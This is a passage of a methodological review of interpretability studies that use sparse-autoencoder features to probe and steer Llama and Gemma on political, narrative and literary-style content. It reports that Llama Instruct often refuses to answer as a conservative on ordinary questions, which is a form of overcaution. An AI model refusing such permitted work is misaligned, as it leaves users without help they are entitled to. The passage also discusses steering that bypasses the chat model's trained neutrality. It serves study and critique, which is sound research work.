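The tweets that most strongly activate feature 32143 are written in the style of an official investigation, with numbered items, lettered sub-points, citations and statistics. They cover subjects such as the January 6 attack on the Capitol, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, civil rights and fentanyl. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam counted, so a probe trained to predict party from these tweets could learn to associate formal, numbered text with Republicans. Instruct writes formal, structured answers on almost any subject, so the feature would slightly raise its Republican score even when the question isn't political. The full-stop feature that seemed to detect AI-written text involved the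 same kind of error.

Tam's explanation is plausible but needs more evidence. Feature 32143 makes the largest contribution on 83 of the 84 prompts, and a feature active on almost everything may be background, like the programming features that Xie found for unrelated instructions. The exception is the steak prompt, which Instruct also answers with a numbered list. The tweets may also come from only a few members, because a numbered series of tweets has a single author. Rewriting the tweets as plain prose would test the explanation. If Tam is right, the activation should fall even though the author's party stays the same. Tam also steered with this feature but printed none of the resulting text, which could have shown whether the feature makes answers more list-like.

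The figure of 0.027 per unit for feature 32143 is also inconsistent with the steering results, where a push of length 6 along the feature changes the score by 0.44, or 0.073 per unit. The two numbers would agree if the decoder direction had a length of about 0.37 and Tam rescaled it to length 1 for steering but not for the decomposition. However, the paper defines alignment using the rescaled direction.

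### Whether training cut the link to the output

Tam concludes that alignment training, later training meant to make a model helpful and safe, left Llama's partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the text. The evidence is that all five policy features were inactive in Instruct on all 84 prompts, and that steering with two of them changed the base model's answers but left Instruct's balanced.

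The following objections to the first piece of evidence are not Tam's and remain untested. The dictionary learned from tweets, while the prompts are short, unfinished sentences, so the policy features may be inactive only because other features score higher on such unfamiliar input. The base model's score of 1.253 for the Heritage Foundation prompt is about 12 standard deviations above the Republican average for tweets, which suggests at least some of the prompts' vectors are very different from those the dictionary learned to reconstruct.

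The same features fire when Instruct reads tweets, which is how Tam found them, so they are not missing from Instruct in general. They were also rarely active in the base model, where the paper describes seven activations out of a possible 420 (five features on each of 84 prompts). Feature 9036 fired on the Heritage Foundation prompt and feature 12677 on six others, including ones about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

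The prompt format could also have affected Instruct's scores. Chat models normally receive each message between fixed start and end markers. If Tam recorded Instruct's vectors at the last token of such an input, that token would have been the same marker for every prompt. That alone could make the vectors more alike and narrow the range of scores, and it could help explain why Instruct used only 244 different features over the 84 prompts, compared with 706 for the base model. Tam doesn't specify the input format or which token was recorded, but Instruct's answers start a new sentence instead of continuing the prompt, which is consistent with the use of markers. Recording both models at the last word of the prompt, without markers, would remove this difference.

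A further objection, also not Tam's, concerns how to interpret the scores under steering. Tam found that steering changed the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both models, and concluded that Instruct's representations still respond. But if α is the strength and d a decoder direction of length 1, the change is

(x + αd)·ω − x·ω = α(d·ω)

The original vector x cancels out, so the result is the same for any model, even an untrained one. Tam notes that the shifts depend only on this product, but still treats their equality as evidence about the model. A score taken at a later layer, after the model has processed the change, would be more informative.

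The text produced under steering is better evidence. Tam tested five features and the full probe direction on 12 prompts at five steering strengths, which gave 360 answers per model. Without steering, the base model defended diversity programmes in the federal government. When steered along feature 9036, it called them a joke, while the Instruct model gave a neutral description.

The examples for feature 19268 are weaker. The base model defended diversity programmes and abortion access when steered along that feature, but it also defended both without steering. Its steered and unsteered answers about abortion begin with the same words.

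The full probe direction was meant to be the control, but the paper reports only its effect on the score and doesn't include the text Instruct wrote. That text matters because pushing along this direction did change Instruct's answers in the first study. If it changed them again, the connection would still exist and the single features would be weak. If it didn't, all the pushes in the second study might have been too weak for Instruct. Tam acknowledges the first study's result and describes Instruct's neutrality as a mask that an intervention can bypass. Together, the two papers support the claim that Instruct resists these pushes better than the base model does, but they don't show that training cut the connection.

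### Two descriptions of feature 19268

The first paper describes feature 19268 as being about voting rights and democracy, while the second describes it as a feature for progressive advocacy. Feature numbers are specific to a dictionary, so these descriptions conflict only if both papers used the same one. They almost certainly did, because both describe a layer 18 dictionary of 32,768 features, with 64 active at a time, trained on the same tweets. The five policy features also have the same numbers and party splits in both papers, which would not happen if Tam had retrained the dictionary with another random seed.

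| Feature | Top 30 tweets | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9036 | 30 Republican | Attacks on the administration | Attacks on Biden |
| 19268 | 30 Democratic | Voting rights and democracy | Progressive legislative advocacy |
| 27699 | 30 Republican | No separate description | Republican opposition |
| 27872 | 29 Republican | No separate description | Crime and inflation |
| 12677 | 28 Democratic | No separate description | Social justice, on abortion and guns |

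For feature 9036 the two descriptions are nearly the same. For feature 19268 they name different concepts, although the same tweets could fit both. A tweet urging the Senate to pass a voting rights bill, for example, is about democracy and is also progressive legislative advocacy. If most of the top 30 are like that, reading them again won't settle which description is better. Texts that fit only one of the two would:

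| Invented text | If the feature follows democracy | If it follows progressive advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| A Democrat urges the Senate to lower drug prices. | Silent | Active |
| A Republican argues that voter ID laws protect democracy. | Active | Silent |
| A historian explains how Athenians chose their officials. | Active | Silent |
| A Democrat urges the Senate to pass a voting rights bill. | Active | Active |

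A feature that fires on the last text but none of the others would need a narrower label, such as "Democratic tweets about voting rights". Such a feature is quite possible because the dictionary was trained only on American politicians' tweets. A feature might also fail to fire on the Athens text because it does not resemble a tweet, so it would be useful to add a tweet about an election in another country.

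The steering examples don't settle what feature 19268 represents either. The printed answers concern diversity programmes and abortion, the subjects of the prompts, and neither mentions voting rights. That fits progressive advocacy slightly better, but the base model already took those positions without steering. Until someone runs a test like the one above, a study of democracy in Llama's output should not use feature 19268 as its measure.

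### Ideological depth in Llama and Gemma

In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They call a model ideologically deep if it can follow political instructions without failing and has a rich set of political features.

To measure the first part, the researchers asked each model 126 questions designed to identify liberal views. Each model answered as itself, as a liberal and as a conservative. In each role it received no argument, a liberal argument or a conservative argument, which makes nine conditions. The researchers recorded each answer as liberal, conservative or null (a refusal or failure to answer).

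Telling a model which role to play had more effect than giving it arguments. Gemma played both roles readily, but Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social issues. Similarly, when the researchers steered the models towards conservative answers, Gemma gave more of them and had no null answers on average. Llama mostly gave more null answers, with averages between 5.5% and 10.5% depending on the method and whether the prompt included an argument.

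Kabir and colleagues explain the difference by the number of political features in each model. They used public dictionaries of about 131,000 features, for layer 14 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma, and report that Gemma activates 7.3 times as many distinct political features. But that figure counts every feature active on a political statement, including any for grammar or punctuation. Their other counts give smaller ratios:

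| Features counted | Gemma | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on any of the 126 statements | 18,458 | 4,412 | 4.2 |
| Active more often on positive than negative examples | 368 | 157 | 2.3 |
| Active more strongly on positive than negative examples | 334 | 167 | 2.0 |
| Kept when the researchers assessed steering ability | 71 | 16 | 4.4 |

The study adds the resulting vector to steer towards liberal answers and subtracts it to steer towards conservative ones, so the positive examples appear to be the liberal answers. If so, the middle two rows leave out features that respond more to conservative answers, and those features are the most relevant to Llama's refusals.

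The design of the dictionaries could explain much of the difference. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) explains that Llama Scope keeps a fixed number of features per token, while Gemma Scope 2 uses a learned threshold for each feature. The original Gemma Scope also uses thresholds. If one dictionary allowed 50 features per token and another averaged 150, the second would usually activate more features on the same statement, regardless of how the two models represented politics. The Llama dictionary also comes from the base model, so it may represent the Instruct model's activations poorly. Kabir and colleagues point out that the two dictionaries have the same size and similar training text, but this doesn't control for either problem. They also didn't test other random seeds, which can change such counts even within one model.

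*Beyond the Surface* also tested whether the features were political by giving GPT-4o-mini only the Neuronpedia labels of the features active on a statement and asking it to name the statement's topic. GPT-4o-mini did much better with Gemma's labels than with Llama's. It confidently answered that no topic fitted in 69% of cases for Llama and 39% for Gemma. Bad labels could produce that result even if Llama's features were good, and He and colleagues found many bad default labels at Llama's next layer. Some of Gemma's success is also doubtful, because the paper counts 34 statements on military spending as correct although its own results table lists them under social welfare.

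To test causation, Kabir and colleagues ablated the 71 selected features in Gemma. Null answers became more common on most topics but stayed at or below 17% on each. They take this as evidence that Llama refuses because it lacks the necessary features, not because of safety training. They acknowledge that ablation may also have damaged Gemma's general ability to follow instructions. The study also had no random control. Even without these problems, the result would show only that ablating these features can make Gemma refuse, and Llama's refusals could still have another cause.

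The meaning of steerability also changed between versions of the paper. The first version, from August 2025, treated resistance and refusal as signs of a more entrenched ideology and associated low steerability with richer political features. Later versions treat a model as deep if it is easy to steer, and treat refusal as a sign of missing features. The first and later versions both report the 7.3-fold difference in feature count, so the count fits either interpretation. Which model counts as deep depends on how the researchers define depth.

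Tam's first study gives another reason to doubt that Llama lacks the features for conservative answers. When Tam pushed the same Instruct model to the right, it wrote fluent conservative arguments against Medicare for All and a higher minimum wage. Tam's prompts were open-ended, while the questions in *Beyond the Surface* had two fixed answers. But a model that can write these arguments has at least some of the knowledge it needs to answer as a conservative, so its refusals may come from training that discourages it from taking that role.

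## Narrative and literary style features

Stories and texts in most literary styles can be about anything and use almost any words, whereas political concepts have their own vocabulary, such as "ballot" and "Senate". The search for narrative or style features therefore depends heavily on how researchers rate texts and who judges the model's writing.

### Rating texts for narrativity

Liu and colleagues took the three parts of narrativity (agency, event sequencing and world building) from the narratologist David Herman. Their instructions to raters add practical tests, such as whether all the actions involve the same one or two characters and whether the reader can easily put "then" between the sentences. World building doesn't need much description, and in a fairy tale the word "kingdom" can be enough.

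The texts come from NarraDetect, a collection of five-sentence passages in 18 genres. Eleven are narrative, including fairy tales, memoirs and novels. The other seven include legal contracts, scientific abstracts and Supreme Court decisions. Three trained annotators rated 394 passages, and Liu and colleagues had three open language models rate the other 13,530. On the 394 passages, each model's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.90 with the human average, so the models' ratings are a reasonable substitute for human ones.

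Even with good narrativity ratings, a feature could pass the cutoff, a rank correlation of 0.5, by responding to some other difference between genres. Fairy tales also differ from contracts in tense, pronouns, dialogue and sentence length. A harder test would be whether a feature separates more narrative passages from less narrative ones within a single genre, such as memoir.

The search covered every layer of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features that passed the cutoff make up 0.1% to 0.6% of the dictionaries. Liu and colleagues applied the same cutoff to attention heads and MLP neurons, and found 2 to 28 heads and 2,534 to 4,157 neurons per model.

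### Removing the features

Liu and colleagues first ablated all the selected features at once and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token in the 394 human-rated passages. Predictions tended to worsen more in passages that people had rated as more narrative. The rank correlation between this worsening and the human rating was 0.83 in GPT-2, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.84 in Llama. Random sets with the same number of features gave correlations of 0.01 to 0.07, the selected neurons gave 0.65 to 0.84, and the attention heads gave at most 0.27.

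These high correlations show that the model uses the features, but they are weak evidence that the features represent narrative. Ablation subtracts z_i d_i, so it removes more when the feature is more active. Liu and colleagues chose the features because they are more active on narrative texts, so ablating them has a larger effect on those texts. Any set of features chosen this way would probably give a positive correlation if it helped prediction at all, even if the features tracked the past tense or short sentences.

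The effect on generated text is more informative. Liu and colleagues wrote 450 pairs of prompts that differ only in the genre they request, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". Gemma and Llama answered each prompt with up to 128 tokens, and two language models that had not rated the passages scored the answers. The table gives average scores across all 900 prompts.

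| | Agency | Events | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma, no ablation** | 2.99 | 2.47 | 2.69 |
| Change after ablating the selected features | −1.86 | −1.40 | −1.27 |
| Change after ablating random features | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| **Llama, no ablation** | 2.92 | 2.38 | 2.62 |
| Change after ablating the selected features | −1.53 | −1.20 | −1.03 |
| Change after ablating random features | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

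Ablation lowers the average agency score of Gemma's stories by 1.86, to about 1.13 on a scale that starts at 1. Gemma's ordinary explanations score 2.17, so ablation removes more agency than turning the stories into explanations would.

Some of that text is what Liu and colleagues call degenerate, meaning nearly empty or mostly repeating itself. Ablating the selected features made 12.7% of Gemma's answers and 14.1% of Llama's degenerate, compared with about 7% for random features in both models. When they left out prompts with degenerate answers, the changes in the table moved by at most 0.11, so these failures don't explain the result. But an answer can be dull and repetitive without meeting the definition, and the judges would rate it low on all three parts.

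### Whether the random sets are a fair control

The random sets match the selected ones only in number. Liu and colleagues drew them from the whole dictionaries, where most features are silent on most texts. Each Gemma dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active on a token. A random set of 2,529 features spread over the 26 layers would therefore contain about 15 active ones per token:

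2,529 × 100 / 16,384 ≈ 15

In Llama, about 50 of 32,768 features are active at each layer, so ablating a random set of 1,211 features removes only about 1.8 active features per token across the whole network. Unsurprisingly, the stories hardly changed. The small number removed may also explain why random ablation had less effect in Llama than in Gemma.

The selected features are probably much more active than the random ones, since the cutoff excludes rare features. The random sets show that removing a given number of features doesn't by itself ruin a story, but not whether removing the same amount of activity would.

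A fairer control would ablate features from the same layers that are as active on stories as the selected features, but just as active on explanations. If the characters and events survived that, the damage from ablating the selected features would be specific to narrative. Liu and colleagues did not exclude the selected features from their random sets, but the overlap is too small to matter much. A random set would contain about 15 of the 2,529 selected features in Gemma, and one or two of those selected in Llama.

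### Stories, facts and hallucinations

Liu and colleagues also tested the ablated models on standard benchmarks. In XStoryCloze, the model reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses which of two endings fits. CosmosQA contains questions about unstated causes and effects in personal blog posts. OpenBookQA, the non-narrative control, contains elementary science questions. The last three benchmarks in the table test whether a model chooses true or well-supported answers. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy beyond the change from random ablation.

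| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| XStoryCloze, Russian | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| XStoryCloze, Chinese | −5.0 | +0.2 |
| XStoryCloze, Hindi | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| CosmosQA | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| FaithDial | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| BEGIN | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The search used only English passages, so the results in Russian, Chinese and Hindi are good evidence that Gemma's features capture more than English wording. In Llama, the differences from random ablation in these languages are too small to distinguish from zero.

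Ablating the selected features harmed story completion but barely affected performance on the science questions. In Gemma, ablating random sets of features harmed performance on the science questions more, so the selected features are not just ones that every task needs. But the selected features are probably inactive on a question about electricity, in which case ablation had little to remove. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is circular to use tasks like story completion to argue that models need narrative to make sense of events, because the tasks that measure sense-making are themselves stories.

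TruthfulQA was included because of a theory that models hallucinate by filling gaps with plausible stories. Both models chose true answers slightly more often without the features, as the theory predicts, but Gemma preferred faithful answers less often on FaithDial. All these tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they don't measure how often a model makes things up in its own writing.

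### Agency, events and world

If models organised narrative as Herman does, removing the features for one part should mostly damage that part. Liu and colleagues assigned each feature to the part whose ratings it followed most closely, then ablated the three groups separately. The table gives the changes for the story prompts.

| Group removed | Features | Agency | Events | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
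| Gemma, agency | 1,016 | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 |
| Gemma, events | 549 | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 |
| Gemma, world | 964 | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 |
| Llama, agency | 416 | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Llama, events | 414 | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| Llama, world | 381 | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the agency group damages agency most, and removing the event group damages events most. But removing the agency group harms the order of events more than removing the event group does (1.96 versus 1.55 in Gemma, 2.02 versus 1.59 in Llama). In Gemma, this could be because the agency group has nearly twice as many features as the event group. In Llama, the two groups are almost the same size, so size can't explain the difference, but the agency features may be more active. Removing the world group has no special effect on world building.

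For example, when asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a rider who swerves to avoid a car and hits a pothole. With the agency features removed, it wrote that repairing a bicycle requires patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. Without the event features, it wrote about a boy called John who has a flat tyre and wants to go to the park, but little happens to him. Without the world features, it still told a story about a flat tyre. The effects are less clear in examples that the researchers drew at random. In one, removing the agency features made Llama repeat that transformation is a process of change.

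Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' idea of narrative is strongly centred on agents. The rating instructions may also produce some of this pattern. They define agency partly by whether a character runs through all the actions, and a good world partly by whether the actions belong together, so a text that loses its main character will tend to lose points on all three scores. The same judge gives all three scores at once, so a poor impression of one may lower the others. Using a separate judge for each score, and testing texts that have events but no characters, such as a clear account of how a glacier forms, would help show how much of the pattern comes from the rating method.

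### Narrative features with labels about punctuation

The Neuronpedia labels of these features contain some information about narrative. A simple classifier using only the labels predicted each feature's group (agency, event or world) with an average F1 score of 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The word "personal" is most common in labels of agency features, "event" in labels of event features and "physical" in labels of world features.

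Some of the features most correlated with narrativity have labels about punctuation. One Gemma feature labelled "punctuation and sentence endings" has a rank correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. Similar features reach 0.81 in Llama and 0.72 in GPT-2. Nearly identical punctuation labels appear in all three groups.

The labels could be right, but a feature might also average higher on stories only because stories tend to have shorter sentences. Every NarraDetect passage has five sentences, so a feature that fires once at the end of each sentence fires about five times in any passage. Liu and colleagues average each feature's activation over all tokens. If a fairy tale has 15 tokens per sentence and a contract has 60, this feature's average is four times as high for the fairy tale.

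Alternatively, the labels could be incomplete. Attention can move information about a whole sentence to its final full stop, so a feature might fire on full stops only after sentences in which somebody does something. A labelling model given a series of marked full stops could easily miss this. Comparing the activation on the full stops in "The king drew his sword." and "Water contains hydrogen." would separate the two explanations, because the sentences are about equally short.

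There is slight evidence that some of the ablated features help to end sentences. Liu and colleagues print four of Gemma's degenerate answers, drawn at random. One is empty, and the other three run for 60 words without a full stop. If the ablation removed part of the model's punctuation, that could explain some of the fall in narrativity.

### "Show, don't tell"

"Show, don't tell" is advice to writers to convey emotion through actions, bodily reactions and sensory detail instead of naming it. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) claims that a single feature controls this style in each of two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B.

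They wrote 60 short scene descriptions by hand and gave each one to the model in three versions. The first asked for free narration, the second told the model to avoid clichés, and the third told it to show, not tell. They looked for the feature whose activation rose most between the first and third versions but was not prominent in the second. The cliché version is a useful control because it excludes features that respond to any instruction to write better. This identified feature 32213 at layer 15 of Llama and feature 15097 at layer 20 of Gemma, from dictionaries of about 131,000 features each.

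However, only the scene descriptions were written by hand, and the model itself wrote the texts that the search compared. The paper warns elsewhere that using a corpus written by the model under study is circular, because the model's habits determine what a technique looks like. The same problem applies here, since if Llama shows rather than tells by mentioning hands, breath and weather, the search will find a feature for those subjects.

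To test the features, Presa and de Oliveira steered both models on a new scene, in which two people break up over dinner. They print one answer with steering and one without for each model:

- **Llama.** The normal answer mentions the "weight of uncertainty" on the couple's faces. The steered one has damp air, streetlamps and a corner table, but also a "melancholy veil" and hearts that weigh heavy. It still names an emotion, which is what the advice forbids.
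- **Gemma.** The steered answer is a better example. It opens with three sounds and then describes an untouched plate of pasta. But the normal answer already has candlelight, sauce that looks like blood and a fork clattering on porcelain, so it was mostly showing before anyone steered it.

The paper illustrates the effect with two pairs of texts, which aren't enough to establish it. For this style, it gives no judge scores, counts of emotion words or comparison with a random feature. It also says that the effect grows steadily with steering strength until the text breaks down, which in Llama means turning into academic prose with citations. It takes this as a sign that the feature controls the style and doesn't just detect it, but it doesn't report measurements of the effect at each strength. A simple test would be to show readers the steered answer, the normal answer and one steered with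 a random feature, and ask them which best avoids naming emotions. Including an answer from a model that was only told to show and not tell would help determine whether the feature adds anything beyond the instruction.

The label may also be too broad. Llama wrote about its body and gestures when the researchers steered it with feature 32213 and asked about its inner experience. A feature for bodily imagery would explain both results, since describing bodies is one way to show emotion.

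The steering strength was 4.5 in Llama and 80 in Gemma, probably because Gemma's residual stream has longer vectors, so it takes a longer push to have the same effect. The researchers attribute such differences mainly to the length of the decoder directions, which is fixed at 1 in Gemma and can vary in Llama. But they rescale every direction to length 1 before steering, so that can't explain the difference.

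### The three-stage check and its failures

Most of the paper's quantitative evidence concerns emotions. Presa and de Oliveira looked for features that make a model write scenes of anger, awe, boredom and so on, and they checked candidates in three stages:

1. **Promoted tokens.** They computed which 25 tokens each feature promotes most and looked for words for the emotion.
2. **Rating.** A language model rated from 1 to 10 how well those tokens fitted the emotion.
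3. **Judging.** They steered the model with the best candidates, and five language models each chose one emotion from a list for every resulting text. At least three had to agree.

Running the stages in this order saves work, because the first takes seconds for a whole dictionary and the last requires generating and judging text. The last stage is still necessary, as the failures show.

| Feature | Promoted tokens | Rating | Judges' verdict on the steered text |
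|---|---|---|---|
| 25003, Llama | "comedy", "comedian" | 10 | Embarrassment in 2 of 3 texts |
| 64849, Llama | Words for beauty | 10 | Awe, not aesthetic appreciation |
| 48527, Gemma | Words for sadness | 10 | Boredom in 2 of 2 texts at two strengths |
| 115327, Llama | "atmospheric", "feeling", "impact" | 7 | Awe in 3 of 3 texts |
| 120000, Llama | Random feature, no target | Not rated | Confusion in 6 of 7 texts |

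The comedy feature may not have failed as badly as the table suggests, because the judges had to pick one emotion, and in a funny scene the reader is amused while the character is often embarrassed. Promoted tokens are a poor guide to what a feature does over a whole scene. The awe feature's promoted tokens fit the emotion only loosely, but all three steered texts passed. A feature for horror promotes word endings such as "-lessly" and "-fully", and it passed in all seven texts.

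The random feature is the most serious case. Its texts were incoherent, and the judges, who had no "none of these" option, called them confused. A feature passed if at least four of its seven texts showed the target emotion and no other emotion appeared in two or more. A random feature that scored six out of seven for confusion would therefore have passed as a confusion feature.

Presa and de Oliveira recognise this problem and recommend random controls in every test, but the problem also weakens some of their other findings. Their chosen confusion feature passed on all three texts. If random steering produces a "confusion" verdict six times in seven, it would also pass on all three about 63% of the time. The judging therefore adds little evidence for the feature, though the feature also promotes words such as "misunderstanding", which is separate evidence in its favour.

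Another feature produced aesthetic appreciation in all three texts at a strength of 8, and confusion in all three at 14. The paper suggests that the two emotions lie next to each other in the model. It seems more likely that the higher strength made the text incoherent. Adding an option for incoherent text to the judges' list would be an easy way to show which explanation is right.

### Small samples and the wrong baseline

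Each result is based on two to seven texts. If two out of two texts pass, the feature's true success rate could still be as low as 22%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The lower limit is 37% for three out of three and 65% for seven out of seven. All twelve of Gemma's basic emotion features scored two out of two.

Some scores are based on fewer texts than they seem to be. A score of 10 out of 10 for nostalgia comes from five judges reading the same two texts. Having five judges helps settle what each text expresses, but it doesn't show what the model's next text would express.

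The paper argues that chance can't explain its results, because five judges picking at random from 15 emotions would have at least three agree on the target only about 0.27% of the time. The calculation is right, but judges who read a text don't pick at random. The results should be compared with those for texts steered by random features, and the confusion verdicts show how much that baseline can differ from random picking. Two random features are too few to measure it. The researchers also tried several strengths for many features and kept the best, and each extra attempt made success more likely.

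No human readers checked the judges. The choice of question also matters a great deal. The judges' agreement was 0.28 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) when Presa and de Oliveira asked whether Gemma's scenes primarily expressed an emotion, but 0.53 when they asked whether the scenes could plausibly evoke it. Llama used explicit emotion words 1.89 times as often as Gemma, so it tended to name emotions that Gemma conveyed indirectly. A judge that looks for a clearly expressed emotion will favour naming emotions, so it would be a poor choice for testing a "show, don't tell" feature.

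### A technique with no single feature

Presa and de Oliveira tested two more literary techniques. In free indirect discourse, the narrator states a character's thoughts without attributing them to the character, as in "She looked at the clock. Late again. Why did he always do this?" Defamiliarisation describes something ordinary as if it were strange, such as a handshake as two people gripping and shaking each other's fingers. For each technique, they wrote 12 pairs of passages. The two passages in a pair had the same content and no emotion words, but only one used the technique.

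For defamiliarisation, feature 14860 in Llama passed in 7 of 10 cases. No single feature was found for free indirect discourse, and the candidate features made the model write defamiliarised prose instead.

They suggest that free indirect discourse depends on structure more than on words, because one of its main signs is the absence of phrases such as "she thought". This is plausible because a feature adds a direction to the residual stream, and it is easier to see how that could introduce a kind of word than how it could keep a phrase out while the character's voice takes over. The search was also weak. With 12 pairs and 131,072 features, about 32 features would differ in the expected direction in every pair by chance if all of them were active on the passages. Most are not, so the real number is lower, but a good candidate could still be hard to pick out. The dictionary may also lack a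 feature that another dictionary would have.

### Steering towards a translator's style

Unlike a named technique, a translator's personal style usually has no definition, so it can only be specified with examples. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used novels in seven languages, each with two published English translations. They wanted a model to translate new paragraphs of *Pinocchio* or *Crime and Punishment* in the style of one translator rather than the other.

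To measure success, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the two translators' styles from each other and from the model's ordinary translations. The classifiers were right 86% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing, so a program can detect differences between the styles.

The steering method needs 20 example paragraphs. For each one, the researchers gave the model the source text, first with the translator's version and then with the model's own, and recorded the feature activations at the last token. They kept the 40 features whose activations gave the most information about which version was in the input. While the model translated, they raised features typical of the translator to their average level on the translator's examples and lowered those typical of machine translation. They then multiplied the result by a strength of α = 5.

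In the table, the first number in each cell is the average probability that the classifier gave to the intended translator. The second is the probability it gave to either human translator.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.10 / 0.21 | 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.08 / 0.24 |
| Prompt with 20 examples | 0.24 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.48 | 0.32 / 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.36 / 0.55 |
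| ReFT | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.38 / 0.53 |
| SAE features | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.46 | 0.31 / 0.59 |

ReFT learns a small change to the model's activations from the same examples. Scalena and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms prompting and other kinds of steering, but it is clearly better at matching the intended translator's style only in the smallest model. In the other two, it does about as well as a prompt with examples. Their method's translations were no worse than the plain ones on a standard quality measure. In Gemma 2 9B, it generated 25.1 tokens per second, compared with 16.8 for the prompt with examples.

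Comparing the two numbers in a cell also shows how specific the style is to the intended translator. Each translator is the target half the time, so a method that only made the text sound more human would give the intended translator about half of the human probability. In Llama, SAE steering gives 0.31 out of 0.59, or 53%, which is almost entirely a general shift towards human translation. In the Gemma models the share is around 70%, so their features carry something specific to the translator. Llama may have done worse because its only dictionary in the study covers one layer, which may not be the best one.

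Contrasting the translator with the other translator, instead of with the model, should give features more specific to that translator. This raised the score for the intended translator from 0.33 to 0.35 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.31 to 0.33 in Llama, and made no difference in the smallest model. The gains are small but fit the idea that the original contrast mostly separates human writing from model writing.

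It is less clear how much the 40 features matter. In the published algorithm, α multiplies the whole reconstructed vector, so it amplifies every active feature, not only the selected ones. The researchers report no run with 40 random features, or with the same amplification but no selection. But results kept improving as they used more examples to choose the features, which would be hard to explain if the choice made no difference.

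At extreme strengths, the classifier failed in the same way as the emotion judges. With α at 50, one French sentence became mostly repetitions of "goodness", and the classifier attributed it to a human translator. At 150, it gave nonsense in some languages a nearly 100% probability of being human. Scalena and colleagues take this as a sign that the features correspond to human-like constructions. A simpler explanation is that the classifier had to choose between three kinds of fluent text, and its training data contained nothing like this nonsense. Their separate quality score exposed the problem, but the emotion tests had no such check.

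### One feature or many

These studies tie a style to one feature, to 40, or to more than a thousand, but the numbers depend mostly on how the researchers searched. Presa and de Oliveira looked for the single feature with the largest difference. Scalena and colleagues chose to use 40. Liu and colleagues kept every feature above a cutoff and counted across all layers. The 1,211 features they found in Llama average about 38 per layer, and many of them may represent the same thing at successive layers because the residual stream passes information along.

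Steering and ablation can also give different answers for the same style, because steering tests whether a feature is sufficient and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Feature 32213 could be enough to produce "show, don't tell" without being the only feature involved. A direct test would be to ablate it while telling Llama to show and not tell. If Llama still wrote in that style, other features would have to be producing it.

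The number of features needed for joy depended on both the model and the question put to the judges. When the judges had to say whether a text primarily expressed joy, one feature was enough in Gemma, but Presa and de Oliveira found no single feature that worked in Llama. When they combined a feature for excitement with one for a reverent, grateful voice, all 15 verdicts, on three texts, were positive. Single features in Llama did pass when the judges chose one emotion from a list or said whether a text could plausibly evoke joy. The difference between Gemma and Llama on the first question could equally come from the models or from their dictionaries. Another dictionary for Llama might have one feature that covers both the excitement and the reverent, grateful voice.

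Most styles also combine several traits. "Show, don't tell" means fewer emotion words, more bodily reactions and more sensory detail, and a text can change in one of these without changing in the others. Zierstek and colleagues had the same difficulty with generated books, where the group of features for explanatory prose didn't behave like a single concept. A token-level dictionary may have no feature for a style that is faint on every token and clear only over a whole page, but a turn-averaged dictionary might have one.

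A better way to count the features behind the style would be to steer with the best feature, then the best two, four, eight and so on, keeping the length of the combined steering vector fixed, and to score each part of the style separately. If the best feature alone changed emotion words, bodily reactions and sensory detail together, and adding more features made no difference, it would be fair to speak of a single feature for the style. If each added feature changed a different part, the style's name would refer to the whole group of features.
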